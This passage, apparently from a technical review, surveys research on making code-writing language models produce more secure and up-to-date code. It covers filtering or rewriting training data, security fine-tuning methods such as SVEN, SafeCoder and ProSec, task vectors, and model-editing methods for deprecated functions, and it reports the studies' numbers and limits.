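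Models also do worse when a language offers no convenient safe function. In Python and Go, one call makes text safe to display on a web page, but in C the model has to write that function itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never left out this step in Python and Go, but always left it out in C. C had the highest overall rate of insecure programs for 27 of the 32 models. Morkonda and colleagues give an example within Python. When asked for a function that sends an image to a visitor, Gemini wrote code that opened whatever file the visitor named. IBM's watsonx used `send_from_directory`, a library function that only sends files from a chosen folder.

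A general request for security has less effect than these differences in libraries. When Peng and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for secure code without vulnerabilities, the share of programs that both worked and were secure on a single attempt rose from 44.5% to 48.2% for GPT-4o mini but fell from 39.6% to 36.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Lagonsin reports gains of 1 to 8 points from a similar instruction on project tasks. In the small test in *Ocassionally Secure*, Gemini's code had more vulnerabilities when the prompt described a security-conscious developer.

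Library maintainers can improve generated code without access to any model. They can make the default call safe, require programmers to choose risky options explicitly, and give the unsafe version a name that makes the danger obvious. Developers can also put a safe helper function in the files that the model reads. These changes also protect people who write code by hand.

A safer default doesn't protect a program that requests an old version of the library, as many generated programs do. It also can't prevent log injection in a program that builds the log line itself and writes it with an ordinary file command.

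### Test scores don't reveal where a weakness came from

The comparison between languages is not a controlled experiment. Calls to Python's token library fail unless they name an algorithm, and this requirement may guide the model as it writes the call. But the requirement has also shaped the public Python code that models learn from. Either effect would produce the 4%. To separate them, researchers could compare the code a model writes for an unfamiliar library with a safe default and for an otherwise identical library without one.

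Cannavale and colleagues blame log injection on "insecure training data idioms", and Morkonda and colleagues attribute Copilot's vulnerabilities to unvetted training code, but neither team examined any training data. Models from many companies make the same mistake, which fits their explanation because those companies probably train on much of the same public code. Rewards for passing functional tests could also explain the shared mistake.

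A lack of knowledge can't explain every case. In several of Kabanov's tests, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote the program without it. Habits from training or a preference for the shortest working solution could still explain the omission.

If an experiment removed vulnerable examples from the training data, CWEval's paired tests would show whether the model then wrote more secure code or just less code that works.

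## Filtering and repairing the training data

Removing flagged code from a training corpus makes a model write less flagged code. In the most informative experiment so far, researchers deleted every function that Semgrep flagged, and security warnings about the model's output fell by about 45%. The model still solved as many programming problems. However, the model was small and had already been trained on two trillion tokens of other material. In this experiment and the others below, researchers also didn't attack the generated programs to test whether they were safer.

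### Deleting, replacing or rewriting code

The simplest approach is to delete suspect code. A static analysis tool scans each function or file, and the corpus builder deletes any that it flags. The tool also flags some harmless code by mistake, and if the builder deletes whole files, one warning can remove a thousand good lines.

The losses fall mainly on tasks that the tool flags as risky. For example, Bandit's default rules include a low-severity warning for Python code that starts another program through the `subprocess` library, even in the form that resists shell injection. A filter that removes all code that triggers a Bandit warning therefore discards many good examples of how to run a command.

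Filters for general quality also have side effects. He et al. describe an experiment in which removing long files improved scores on short tasks when computing power was limited, but made the model worse at long files. CleanTest, a filter for Java unit tests, shortened training by 10% to 25% and improved most results, but the tests generated by one model compiled less often afterwards.

Jahanshahi and Mockus propose using their audit method to find a newer version of each file and replace the old one with it. The dataset builder repeats this until no newer version turns up. The method can also update a build file that requests an old library, if somebody later changed the version number.

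The builder often has to choose between several newer versions of a file. In the sample from the full list, 788,059 old files had 1,462,363 newer versions, an average of nearly two each, and some of these were probably adaptations for one project rather than fixes. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that an update can introduce new bugs, and they did not train a model on the updated files. Replacement also cannot improve the majority of files, which nobody has ever modified.

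A language model can rewrite faulty code without needing a later version of it. The model receives the code, usually with a description of the fault, and writes a corrected form. The dataset's builder can scan the result again, but most code in a corpus has no tests to check whether the rewritten code still works as intended.

Deletion and repair have different effects on the frequencies that a model learns. Suppose a corpus has b insecure examples of a task and g safe ones, and the tool finds a share r of the insecure ones. If there are no false alarms and every repair works, the insecure share becomes

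after deletion: (1 − r)b / ((1 − r)b + g)

after replacement or rewriting: (1 − r)b / (b + g)

The earlier invented example had 540 insecure and 60 safe customer lookups in short scripts, so 90% were insecure.

| Insecure lookups the tool finds | Insecure share after deletion | Insecure share after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87% | 68% |
| 50% | 82% | 45% |
| 79% | 65% | 19% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% |

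Repairing insecure code in the training data works better than deleting it because each corrected snippet adds a safe example. The advantage is largest where insecure code is the norm, as with TLS code on Stack Overflow, and small where most examples are already safe.

### Five prompts and one SQL answer

Xia and Alalfi started with 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and their descriptions. They removed the 6,965 functions (about 6%) that Bandit flagged, without checking the warnings by hand. They then trained two copies of CodeT5, an older code model with fewer than a billion parameters, one on the original dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The copy trained on the filtered dataset wrote code with fewer security issues.

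The test consisted of five short descriptions of risky tasks. Xia and Alalfi submitted each one three times, but the models gave the same answer every time, so there are only five answers per model to compare. These were their verdicts:

| Task | Model trained on all functions | Model trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Unusable | Unusable |
| Find a user in a SQL database | Needs correction, insecure | Needs correction, secure |
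| Run a shell command | Unusable | Unusable |
| Evaluate an expression | Unusable | Unusable |
| Read data from a file | Correct, secure | Correct, secure |

Several of the unusable programs repeated the same few lines dozens of times. The first model's file reader should not have been rated "correct", because it stores the data in one variable and returns another.

The whole security difference between the two models comes from the SQL task. The filtered model used question marks as placeholders, as a safe query does, while the other model inserted the username into the command. But the "secure" answer repeats the condition `username = ?` about ten times, never supplies a username, and returns `True` without checking the query result. The code does not run as written, which by itself prevents injection.

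Even a working answer would not have shown that filtering helped. Two training runs can differ on one prompt for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as the loss of 6% of the data. If filtering had no effect, a single difference would still favour the filtered model half the time. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak, although they state more firmly in their abstract that the filtered model produced fewer security issues.

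### Retraining on code that passed Semgrep

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the audit with 686 Semgrep rules as part of a much larger experiment, described in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack. They fine-tuned a second copy on the 4,156,154 functions that remained after they deleted 219,723 with warnings and 37,253 with syntax errors. Both copies wrote code for the same 551,641 descriptions.

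The share of generated functions with at least one warning fell from 5.85% to 2.16%. Although 582 of the 686 rules concern security, most of the warnings were about other things. The paper gives the total number of warnings and the percentage of each type, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Type of warning | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
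| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |

Functions with security warnings made up only about 1% of the training set, yet security warnings in generated code fell by nearly half after the cleaning. Improta and colleagues removed all types of flagged code together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of deleting those functions. The cleaned set was also slightly smaller, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

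The second copy's code still triggered about 2,760 security warnings, although the copy was fine-tuned on functions that had none. The model may have learned insecure patterns from its pretraining data, which Improta and colleagues could not filter. Before any fine-tuning, its code for the same descriptions triggered about 5,150 warnings, slightly more than after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

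Syntax errors fell much less, from 7.13% to 6.68% of the output. The second copy was fine-tuned only on valid functions and still wrote invalid code nearly as often as the first, so the fine-tuning data probably did not cause most of these errors. Filtering did not noticeably affect whether programs worked. The two copies solved 51% and 50% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a common programming test.

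The experiment's main weakness is that it used Semgrep both to select the training code and to evaluate the output. A model trained on code without Semgrep warnings should write code without Semgrep warnings, but some of that code may be insecure in ways the rules don't cover. Two of the researchers checked 400 warnings and judged 97.75% of them correct, but they did not measure how many weaknesses Semgrep missed.

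A correct warning can also concern harmless code. In the paper's example, a function computes a hash from the number of a vehicle listing. The first copy used MD5 and triggered a security warning, which the second avoided by using SHA-256. If the hash only labels a row in a table, switching to SHA-256 does not improve security.

The experiment gives little information about outdated code. Only 20 of the rules concern compatibility, and they produced at most a few dozen warnings in either model's output.

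### Experiments with rewritten code

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a large language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, to remove code smells such as confusing names, needless nesting and dead code. SonarQube, a static analysis tool, found 203,180 smells in the roughly 450,000 Python functions of CodeSearchNet, two thirds of them involving names. After the model rewrote the flagged code, SonarQube found 17,075.

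The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the rewritten ones, and had each version write 1,000 functions. The table shows the number of smells in that output.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on original code | Trained on rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 126 | 154 | 26 |
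| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16 billion | 137 | 167 | 34 |

Rewritten data reduced the smells by 61% to 83% compared with the original data. This comparison is fairer than one based on deleting data, because both datasets contain the same tasks. However, most of the improvement came from better names. The study did not measure security, and a naming habit may be easier to correct than a missing security check.

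Rewriting also damaged some code. When Xue and colleagues ran the tests of 50 projects, 91.3% of the rewrites still worked. The rate was 72.4% for functions with too many parameters, which often require changes in several places. If the overall rate holds for the whole collection, nearly 18,000 rewrites broke the code or changed what it does.

A rewriting model can sometimes override a checker's false positive, though. SonarQube flagged a function for using both `return` and `yield`, a combination that caused an error before Python 3.3. The function was written for a later version, and the model left it unchanged.

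Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, compared filtering with rewriting at a larger scale. They continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code. The Python files came from smol, the smaller list that Jahanshahi and Mockus audited.

Removing files with syntax errors reduced the collection from about 41 million files to 37 million. Filtering with a style checker then cut it to 24.1 million. Together these filters raised the HumanEval score by only one or two points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the remaining files, first to improve their style and then to make each one complete and efficient. This rewriting added about 14 points.

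Part of that gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, because the model added missing code and better algorithms as well as tidying up. Rewriting doesn't always help. In DataRecipe, a similar project described by He and colleagues, the separate rewriting steps brought no significant overall improvement.

The style changes lowered scores on MBPP, another programming test, by about 10 points. MBPP's tests call functions by names that are often unconventional, and training on the rewritten data had led the model to use conventional ones. Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP from their evaluation because it hid the model's real ability. But a programmer whose project requires an unusual function name could have the same problem.

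Fujii and colleagues did not test security, and they warn that insecure patterns may remain in the data. A model that rewrites training code can also add its own weaknesses to the data. Nearly all models in the CWEval tests wrote logs that an attacker could forge, so one of those models would probably leave this flaw in the files it rewrites and might add it to others.

### What filtering can't fix

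The case for filtering is that cleaning the data once protects everyone who uses the model, including people who never ask for secure code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists removing vulnerable samples as part of a "comprehensive defense system" for training data. The Semgrep experiment suggests that filtering reduces insecure output, but several problems would remain even with a much larger effort.

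Detectors miss too much insecure code. CyberSecEval's detector found 79% of the insecure passages its rules covered, and no set of rules covers every weakness. Replacing the rules with a language model does not solve this. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites a study in which language-model detectors missed more than 75% of real JavaScript vulnerabilities when the researchers strictly limited false alarms. Even if such a detector found a quarter of the insecure code in the lookup example, deleting it would lower the insecure share only from 90% to 87%.

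The same code can also be safe in one program and dangerous in another. A function that opens any file the user names is harmless in a script that only its owner runs, but dangerous on a public website. Xia and Alalfi, and Improta and colleagues, both filtered single functions, which often don't show where the input comes from. A filter strict enough to remove the dangerous examples would also delete many ordinary examples of reading a file.

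What counts as outdated code keeps changing. In 2020, a careful corpus builder would have replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq`, which PyTorch's developers deprecated the following year. Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that people also keep discovering bugs, and they suggest regularly applying their updates to the corpus. This keeps the corpus current, but a model trained on an earlier version needs further training to benefit.

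Removing flawed code can't teach a model a safeguard that the corpus rarely shows. That requires adding secure examples, as *Secure-Instruct* (2025) does by generating them from MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses.

There is also a reason to keep some bad code in the training data: people use code models to review programs, and a model trained without any injectable queries may not recognise one. A model may also need to have been trained on an old function to replace it. None of the filtering experiments above tested whether cleaning the data made a model worse at finding vulnerabilities, so the size of this effect is unknown.

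### Labelling bad code instead of deleting it

Jahanshahi and Mockus say that corpus builders should exclude problematic code or at least flag it as high risk. A flag could be a comment that the builder's software inserts before training:

```python
# INSECURE: puts user input into an SQL command (CWE-89)
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

A model trained on insecure code labelled with a warning would learn to predict the insecure form after such a warning. If it separates labelled from unlabelled code perfectly, labelling has the same effect on ordinary requests as deleting the insecure code. Unlike deletion, labelling keeps the examples in the training data, so the model also learns what is wrong with them.

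Experiments by Betley and colleagues give indirect support, since the effect of insecure answers on a model's general behaviour depended on the reason given in the request. However, they fine-tuned models on a narrow set of conversations, and the result may not carry over to comments scattered through a huge corpus.

Labels work particularly well for deprecated functions, because a note such as "deprecated since PyTorch 1.2" stays true and the old call remains useful to people who maintain old projects. Labeling errors are a bigger problem for security. A false alarm teaches the model that harmless code is dangerous, and if the builder also labels code as secure, code with a missed weakness gets that label too.

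Some developers already train models on explanations of faults in code at a large scale. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training mix with about 2.1 trillion tokens of curated code and material made from it, counting repeated passes. The mix includes the original code, rewritten versions, and reviews that criticise real code and suggest improvements. The reviews cover code quality in general, so their effect on security is unclear.

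### Filtering at the scale of a full corpus

At least one team has removed vulnerable code before training a model from scratch. In *aiXcoder-7B*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 3.5 terabytes of source code from The Stack and their own downloads. They scanned it with SonarQube for defects and vulnerabilities and deleted the files it flagged. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens of code and ordinary text.

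This shows that a developer can scan and filter a corpus of that size, but not how much the filter helped, because Jiang and colleagues compared the model with other developers' models, which differ in design and training as well as data. The comparison used six tests of code completion. Other large filtering projects have focused on general quality. *Seed-Coder* (2025), for instance, used language models to select a corpus of 6 trillion tokens.

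The leading laboratories may also filter their training data for security, but they keep that data secret. To measure the effect of filtering at this scale, a developer would have to pretrain a second model on the unfiltered data and attack the code that both models write. Training the second model would cost far more than scanning the corpus.

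## Security training and editing of a trained model

Developers can change what a trained model writes without repeating its pretraining, either by training it further on a small set of chosen examples or by altering selected weights directly. Security training has raised the share of secure code from roughly 60% to 90% on short tasks that cover the same weaknesses as the training examples. On broader tasks, some of the same methods made models write less code that was both working and secure. Editing can replace an outdated function name in a few seconds, but when researchers applied editing methods repeatedly to one model, most of the methods ruined it.

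### Learning from vulnerable and fixed code

Much of this work builds on SVEN, which He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained on pairs of functions from GitHub. Each pair has the version before a security fix and the version after it. The lines that the programmer changed decide whether the function is secure, so the training concentrates on those. In this pair from SafeCoder, a later method, only one number differs:

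```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # vulnerable
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # fixed
```

The number sets the length of an encryption key, which should be at least 2,048 bits for RSA. SafeCoder comes from He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. In simplified form, its loss for such a pair is

L = −Σ log P(fixed token) − Σ log(1 − P(vulnerable token)),

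where both sums cover only the tokens that the fix changed. The first part shrinks as the fixed token becomes more probable, and the second shrinks as the vulnerable token becomes less probable. Suppose a model gives `2048` a probability of 0.3 and `1024` a probability of 0.7. The loss is then 1.20 + 1.20, or about 2.4. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.2.

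SVEN also raises the probability of one version relative to the other, but it does not change the model's weights. It trains two prefixes, lists of numbers placed before the prompt as if the model had already read some text. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards insecure code. The loss also penalises changes in the model's probabilities for lines that are the same in both versions, to preserve the model's ability to write working programs.

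He and Vechev selected 803 pairs by hand, in Python, C and C++, covering nine weaknesses. They tested the secure prefix on 18 short tasks with the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model and used CodeQL to check the results. The share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. A plain comment stating that the following code was secure had no such effect. With the prefix, the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

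They also trained SVEN on 15,207 pairs, about 19 times as many, by including every function that changed in the same collections of commits. The larger set gave worse results for both security and functional correctness. Many of its pairs were not security fixes. One collection listed a commit as a path traversal fix because its message contained "path" and "fix", although the programmer had only changed a directory name.

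Careful automatic selection can also produce useful training data. He, Vero and colleagues started with 145 million commits and used keywords and size limits to cut them to about 150,000. They then ran CodeQL on the code before and after each change, which succeeded for about 25,000 commits. They kept a commit only if the change removed all warnings of the relevant type, which left 1,211 samples, or 465 after balancing and cleaning. Adding these to SVEN's pairs raised the share of secure programs written by StarCoder-1B, a small code model, from 74.1% to 92.1%, mainly because the new pairs covered weaknesses that SVEN's did not.

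SafeCoder mixes the security pairs with ordinary instruction examples and updates the model's weights. Across six models with one to seven billion parameters, 59% to 70% of generated programs were secure after ordinary instruction training alone, compared with 89% to 93% after SafeCoder training. First-attempt scores on HumanEval fell by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points across the six models. StarCoder-1B reached only 79.9% secure programs when the loss covered whole programs instead of concentrating on the changed tokens. However, SafeCoder used CodeQL both to select the new training pairs and to assess the final programs, the same weakness as in Improta and colleagues' filtering experiment with Semgrep.

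### Preference training

Real security fixes are scarce, as the drop from 145 million commits to 465 pairs shows. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) generated its own fixes. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary programming requests with situations in which a particular CWE weakness is likely. The model to be improved then answered each request several times. When a static analyser flagged an answer, the same model received the warning and wrote a corrected version, which was kept if the analyser no longer flagged it.

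They trained the model to prefer the corrected program with this loss:

L = −log σ(β[s(fixed) − s(vulnerable)] − γ)

Here s is the average log-probability of a program's tokens, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference in s between the two programs, and γ sets how much higher s should be for the fixed program. The loss depends only on that difference, whereas SafeCoder's loss treats each version separately.

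A model trained only on such pairs might add security measures where they do not belong, for instance by converting text for a web page in a program that only prints to a terminal. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second type of pair, in which the request is ordinary and the preferred answer is the model's normal one.

| Model | Vulnerable before | After training on SafeCoder's pairs | After ProSec |
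|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% |

The test used 694 prompts from CyberSecEval. ProSec's training set had about 10,000 entries, around seven times as many as SafeCoder's, but size does not explain the whole advantage. In a smaller test with Phi-3-mini, training on a subset of ProSec's data no larger than SafeCoder's set left 28.9% of programs vulnerable, compared with 33.1% after training on SafeCoder's. Both models' scores on ordinary programming tests rose slightly after ProSec training.

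The pairs of ordinary answers were needed to preserve the model's general programming ability. When Xu and colleagues used only a tenth of them, the share of vulnerable programs fell to 5.9%, the best security result in the study, but the model's score on an ordinary programming test dropped from about 43% to 15%.

This risk also applies to reinforcement learning, which Xu and colleagues suggest as a next step. The model would write new programs throughout training, and a compiler and static analyser would supply the reward for each one. The reward would also have to depend on functional tests, because code that does nothing can pass both checks.

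### Security gains that break programs

The original studies of SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec measured security on one set of tasks and tested whether code worked on another. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) applied both checks to the same programs. It tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that change the prompt or the choice of tokens, using two collections of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. A program counted as secure only if none of three static analysers found a problem.

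SVEN and SafeCoder both lowered the share of programs that worked and were secure on the first collection, BigCodeBench. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, SVEN turned 69 working but insecure programs into ones that passed the analysers but failed their functional tests. Dai and colleagues read all 69 and found that SVEN had simply removed the risky code in about three quarters of them. SafeCoder also made 20 insecure programs pass the analysers but fail their functional tests, 60% of them by removing code.

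SVEN and SafeCoder also broke programs that had no vulnerabilities to remove. Of the programs that had worked and been secure before, 59% stopped working with SVEN and 28% with SafeCoder.

Dai and colleagues checked by hand 44 programs that the model Mistral had written with SVEN. They judged 21 vulnerable, of which CodeQL had found two. This makes CodeQL unreliable for judging whether methods like SVEN produce secure code in general. The original SVEN results were not necessarily wrong by the same amount, because He and Vechev used a CodeQL query suited to the weakness in each task.

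The second collection is weaker evidence. A language model wrote its tests, and even GPT-4o passed all of them on only 8.7% of tasks, so some failures may reflect faulty tests rather than faulty code. The study also covers mostly small, older models, which may lose more ability in further training than large ones. Still, faulty tests are unlikely to explain the broken programs on BigCodeBench, since the unmodified models had passed the same tests.

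### Adding and subtracting weight changes

A more recent method tries to separate security from everything else that a model picks up during fine-tuning. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, train one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a task vector, a list of how much each weight changed. The final weights are

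W = W₀ + (W_secure − W₀) − 1.5(W_vulnerable − W₀).

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, rises to 0.54 in the secure copy and falls to 0.47 in the vulnerable one. Its final value is 0.50 + 0.04 + 0.045, or 0.585, so the method exaggerates the difference. If the weight instead rises to 0.54 in the secure copy and 0.53 in the vulnerable one, its final value is 0.495. The two changes nearly cancel, which makes sense if both copies were learning something unrelated to security, such as the format of the training examples.

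With ordinary fine-tuning on SVEN's 803 pairs, the weights of the secure and vulnerable copies changed in similar directions, because most of the code in each pair is the same. With preference training focused on the tokens that differ within each pair, the two copies' task vectors (their weight changes from training) pointed in roughly opposite directions in four of the six models and were nearly unrelated in the other two.

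Wang, Das and colleagues ran functional tests and CodeQL on the same programs. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of programs written for 17 tasks that both worked and were secure.

| Model | Unmodified | SVEN | SafeCoder | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 73.4 |
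| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1 | 75.5 | 79.3 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 74.8 |

The task vectors did little harm to the code's functionality. The share of working programs fell by up to 3.6 percentage points in three of these models and rose in both Qwen models. The results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the factor of 1.5 after comparing several values on the same 17 tasks. Larger factors sometimes broke the code.

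SafeCoder improved the combined score of all five models on these 17 tasks, although Dai and colleagues found that it lowered combined scores on BigCodeBench. The choice of tasks is a likely reason for the difference. The 17 tasks target the nine weaknesses in SVEN's training pairs, which SafeCoder's training data also includes, while BigCodeBench covers a wide range of programming. Security training can therefore help on tasks that resemble its examples and do harm on others, so a developer would need to test both kinds before releasing the model.

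### Weaknesses missing from the training data

Evidence is mixed on whether security training helps a model avoid weaknesses that the training did not cover. SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 53.4% to 77.1% on four weaknesses absent from its training pairs, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another 13. In one task on file permissions, the share fell by almost 20 percentage points.

SafeCoder did not consistently improve security on weaknesses it had not covered. The share of secure code rose by about ten percentage points for Mistral but changed by at most four points for the other three models, falling for two of them. He, Vero and colleagues conclude that the method does not generalise strongly from one weakness to another.

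Wang, Das and colleagues report larger gains, of 2 to 39 points in the combined score, on 12 tasks involving four weaknesses outside their training pairs. These gains are less impressive because some of the tasks closely resemble ones for weaknesses that the training did cover. For instance, one "unseen" task and a task for a weakness in the training pairs both ask for the value at a user-chosen position in an array.

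Most of the gain also came from programs working more often. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the share of programs that worked rose from 41.7% to 80.8%, while the share of working programs that were secure rose only from 88.0% to 93.8%. The training examples used the same prompt format as the test, which may have helped the model follow the instructions.

Training on one weakness most plausibly helps with another when both call for the same habit, such as checking a number before using it as a position in memory. A weakness that needs a different defence will probably need new training pairs. SVEN's pairs cover nine weaknesses but not log injection, which nearly every model in the CWEval tests got wrong.

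### Does the insecure pattern disappear?

SVEN never changes the model's weights, so the insecure pattern stays in the model. Removing the prefix restores the original behaviour. SVEN's insecure prefix lowered CodeGen's share of secure programs to 36.8% while barely affecting how often its code worked. With the secure prefix, programs were safer when sampling favoured the most probable tokens more strongly, which suggests that the insecure versions were still possible but less probable.

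SafeCoder and ProSec change the weights, but their losses also act on probabilities and do not delete anything the model has learned. In the RSA example, SafeCoder's penalty for the short key is about 0.1 when the key's probability is 10% and 0.01 when it is 1%, so the loss has less room to fall as the probability drops. At 1%, a model that writes 100,000 calls to generate RSA keys would still produce about 1,000 short keys.

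ProSec's data also suggests that the models could already write many of the secure versions, because they could often correct their own programs when given the analyser's warning. The training therefore mainly had to make them write the secure version on the first attempt.

If security training only changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, later training can change them back, as Giordani thinks happened to safety training in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. To test whether security training lasts, researchers could fine-tune a secured model on ordinary code from public projects and then repeat the security tests. The results would matter to any company that adapts a secured model to its own code.

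### How an edit changes selected weights

Outdated functions look like an easier target, since the change is often from one known name to another. Model editing tries to make a single change of this kind without affecting anything else. In a locate-and-edit method such as ROME, the software first identifies a layer of the model where the relevant knowledge seems to be stored. That layer multiplies k, a list of numbers representing the context, by a matrix of weights W. The software then works out an output v that would lead the model to write the new name, and changes W so that this context produces it. In simplified form, the new matrix is

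W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For a different context k₂, the output shifts by the same amount times kᵀk₂ / kᵀk, which measures how much the two contexts overlap. If this fraction is 0.9, the output for k₂ shifts by 90% as much, and if it is 0, the output doesn't change. The edit works well only if the contexts that need the new function overlap with k and all others do not.

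Code often fails to meet this condition. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu et al., 2025) points out that researchers designed these methods for facts such as who is president, where the subject's name identifies the fact. Two programs that both need `torch.linalg.svd` may have little else in common.

Other editing methods avoid this calculation. GRACE stores each correction with its context in a separate memory and uses it only when a new context closely resembles the stored one. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer and limits how much its weights can change. AdaLoRA leaves the original weights in place and trains small additional matrices across all layers, giving more capacity to the layers that matter most.

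### Ten editing methods compared

Lin and colleagues tested ten methods on Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, CodeGemma 2B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. They took the 145 pairs of old and new functions in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* and collected real code that called the new functions. For each model, they kept only the prompts for which it wrote the old function in all three attempts, which left between 905 and 1,401 prompts per model.

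After each edit, they tested the model on the original prompt, a rewritten version of it and a different prompt that had also led to the old function. They also gave the model similar-looking code that used neither function, to see whether its answer stayed the same. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The first three columns give the percentage of answers that used the new function, and the last gives the percentage of unrelated function calls that matched the original model's.

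| Method | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt | Different prompt | Unrelated calls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| FT-L | 58.4 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 96.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

ROME failed to make the correction and damaged unrelated code. GRACE preserved unrelated code because it rarely had any effect outside the exact prompt it had stored. AdaLoRA made the correction in most new contexts but changed about half of the unrelated calls.

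Lin and colleagues propose AdaLoRA-L to limit that damage. For each function, they measure how strongly each layer affects the probability of the new name by averaging the squared gradients of the layer's weights. Layers that score highly for all functions probably hold general knowledge, so the method does not edit them. It edits only a few layers that matter mainly for the function in question, eight in Qwen2.5-Coder.

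This also raised the share of unrelated calls that the other two models preserved, from 51% to 86% for CodeGemma and from 55% to 80% for DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score was 46.9% before editing, 46.3% after AdaLoRA-L and 36.6% after AdaLoRA. An edit took about four seconds on average.

A correct function name does not guarantee a working call. When Qwen2.5-Coder received a different prompt after an AdaLoRA-L edit, the full line it wrote matched the original programmer's in only 21% of cases. Some of the other lines may also have been valid, but Lin and colleagues did not run the code.

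### Whether edited models use the new function

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, did run the code. They invented changes to 140 Python functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple` or giving `heappush` an extra required input, and built a version of Python in which only the changed forms worked. They then tested seven editing methods on three models with about seven billion parameters each. The table shows the range across the models in the percentage of problems solved within five attempts. Before editing, the models solved all of these problems.

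| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Other functions, one edit | Changed functions, many edits | Other functions, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 64–69 | 83–93 | 52–58 | 81–95 |
| FT-L | 63–68 | 80–92 | 26–42 | 33–40 |
| PMET | 25–65 | 37–91 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 23–58 | 28–81 | 0 | 0 |

PMET and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods that spread each edit over several layers of a model. After many PMET edits, one model wrote `def` over and over.

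Even the better scores overstate how often the edits worked, because a model can avoid a changed function, for example by writing a loop instead of calling `max`, and still pass the tests. Chhetri and colleagues looked separately at problems where the original model had used the changed function. After a GRACE edit, the models solved 38% to 48% of these, but used the new form correctly in only 13% to 19%. On a small set of problems that could not be solved without the changed function, no method scored above 20%.

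Every function in Lin and colleagues' test was deprecated before the training cutoffs of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma, so those models had probably seen the replacements and only needed to use them instead. Chhetri and colleagues invented their changes so that the models could not already know them, which made the task harder and less like ordinary library updates. Editing therefore looks more promising for correcting a model's use of deprecated functions than for teaching it a function released after its cutoff.

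Chhetri and colleagues did not test AdaLoRA or AdaLoRA-L, so it is unclear whether those methods still work after repeated edits. Keeping a model up to date would require many edits. Chhetri and colleagues counted 200 interface changes in pandas alone between versions 1.0 and 1.5.

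## Retrieval, decoding rules and checks when code is generated

A tool that corrects code as a model writes it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its developers can update it as soon as a library or security advice changes. These tools work best when the right answer is a known name or number. In tests, they have replaced more than 85% of deprecated functions and over 90% of outdated library versions. Their effect on security is smaller and less certain, because most of them depend on rules that miss many weaknesses and flag some harmless code.

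### Forum comments as security advice

Retrieval means searching a collection of text and adding the results to the prompt. It usually happens before the model writes anything, with the user's request as the search query. But a request for code that looks up a customer by name is unlikely to turn up a warning about SQL injection. *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) therefore searches with the code the model has already written.

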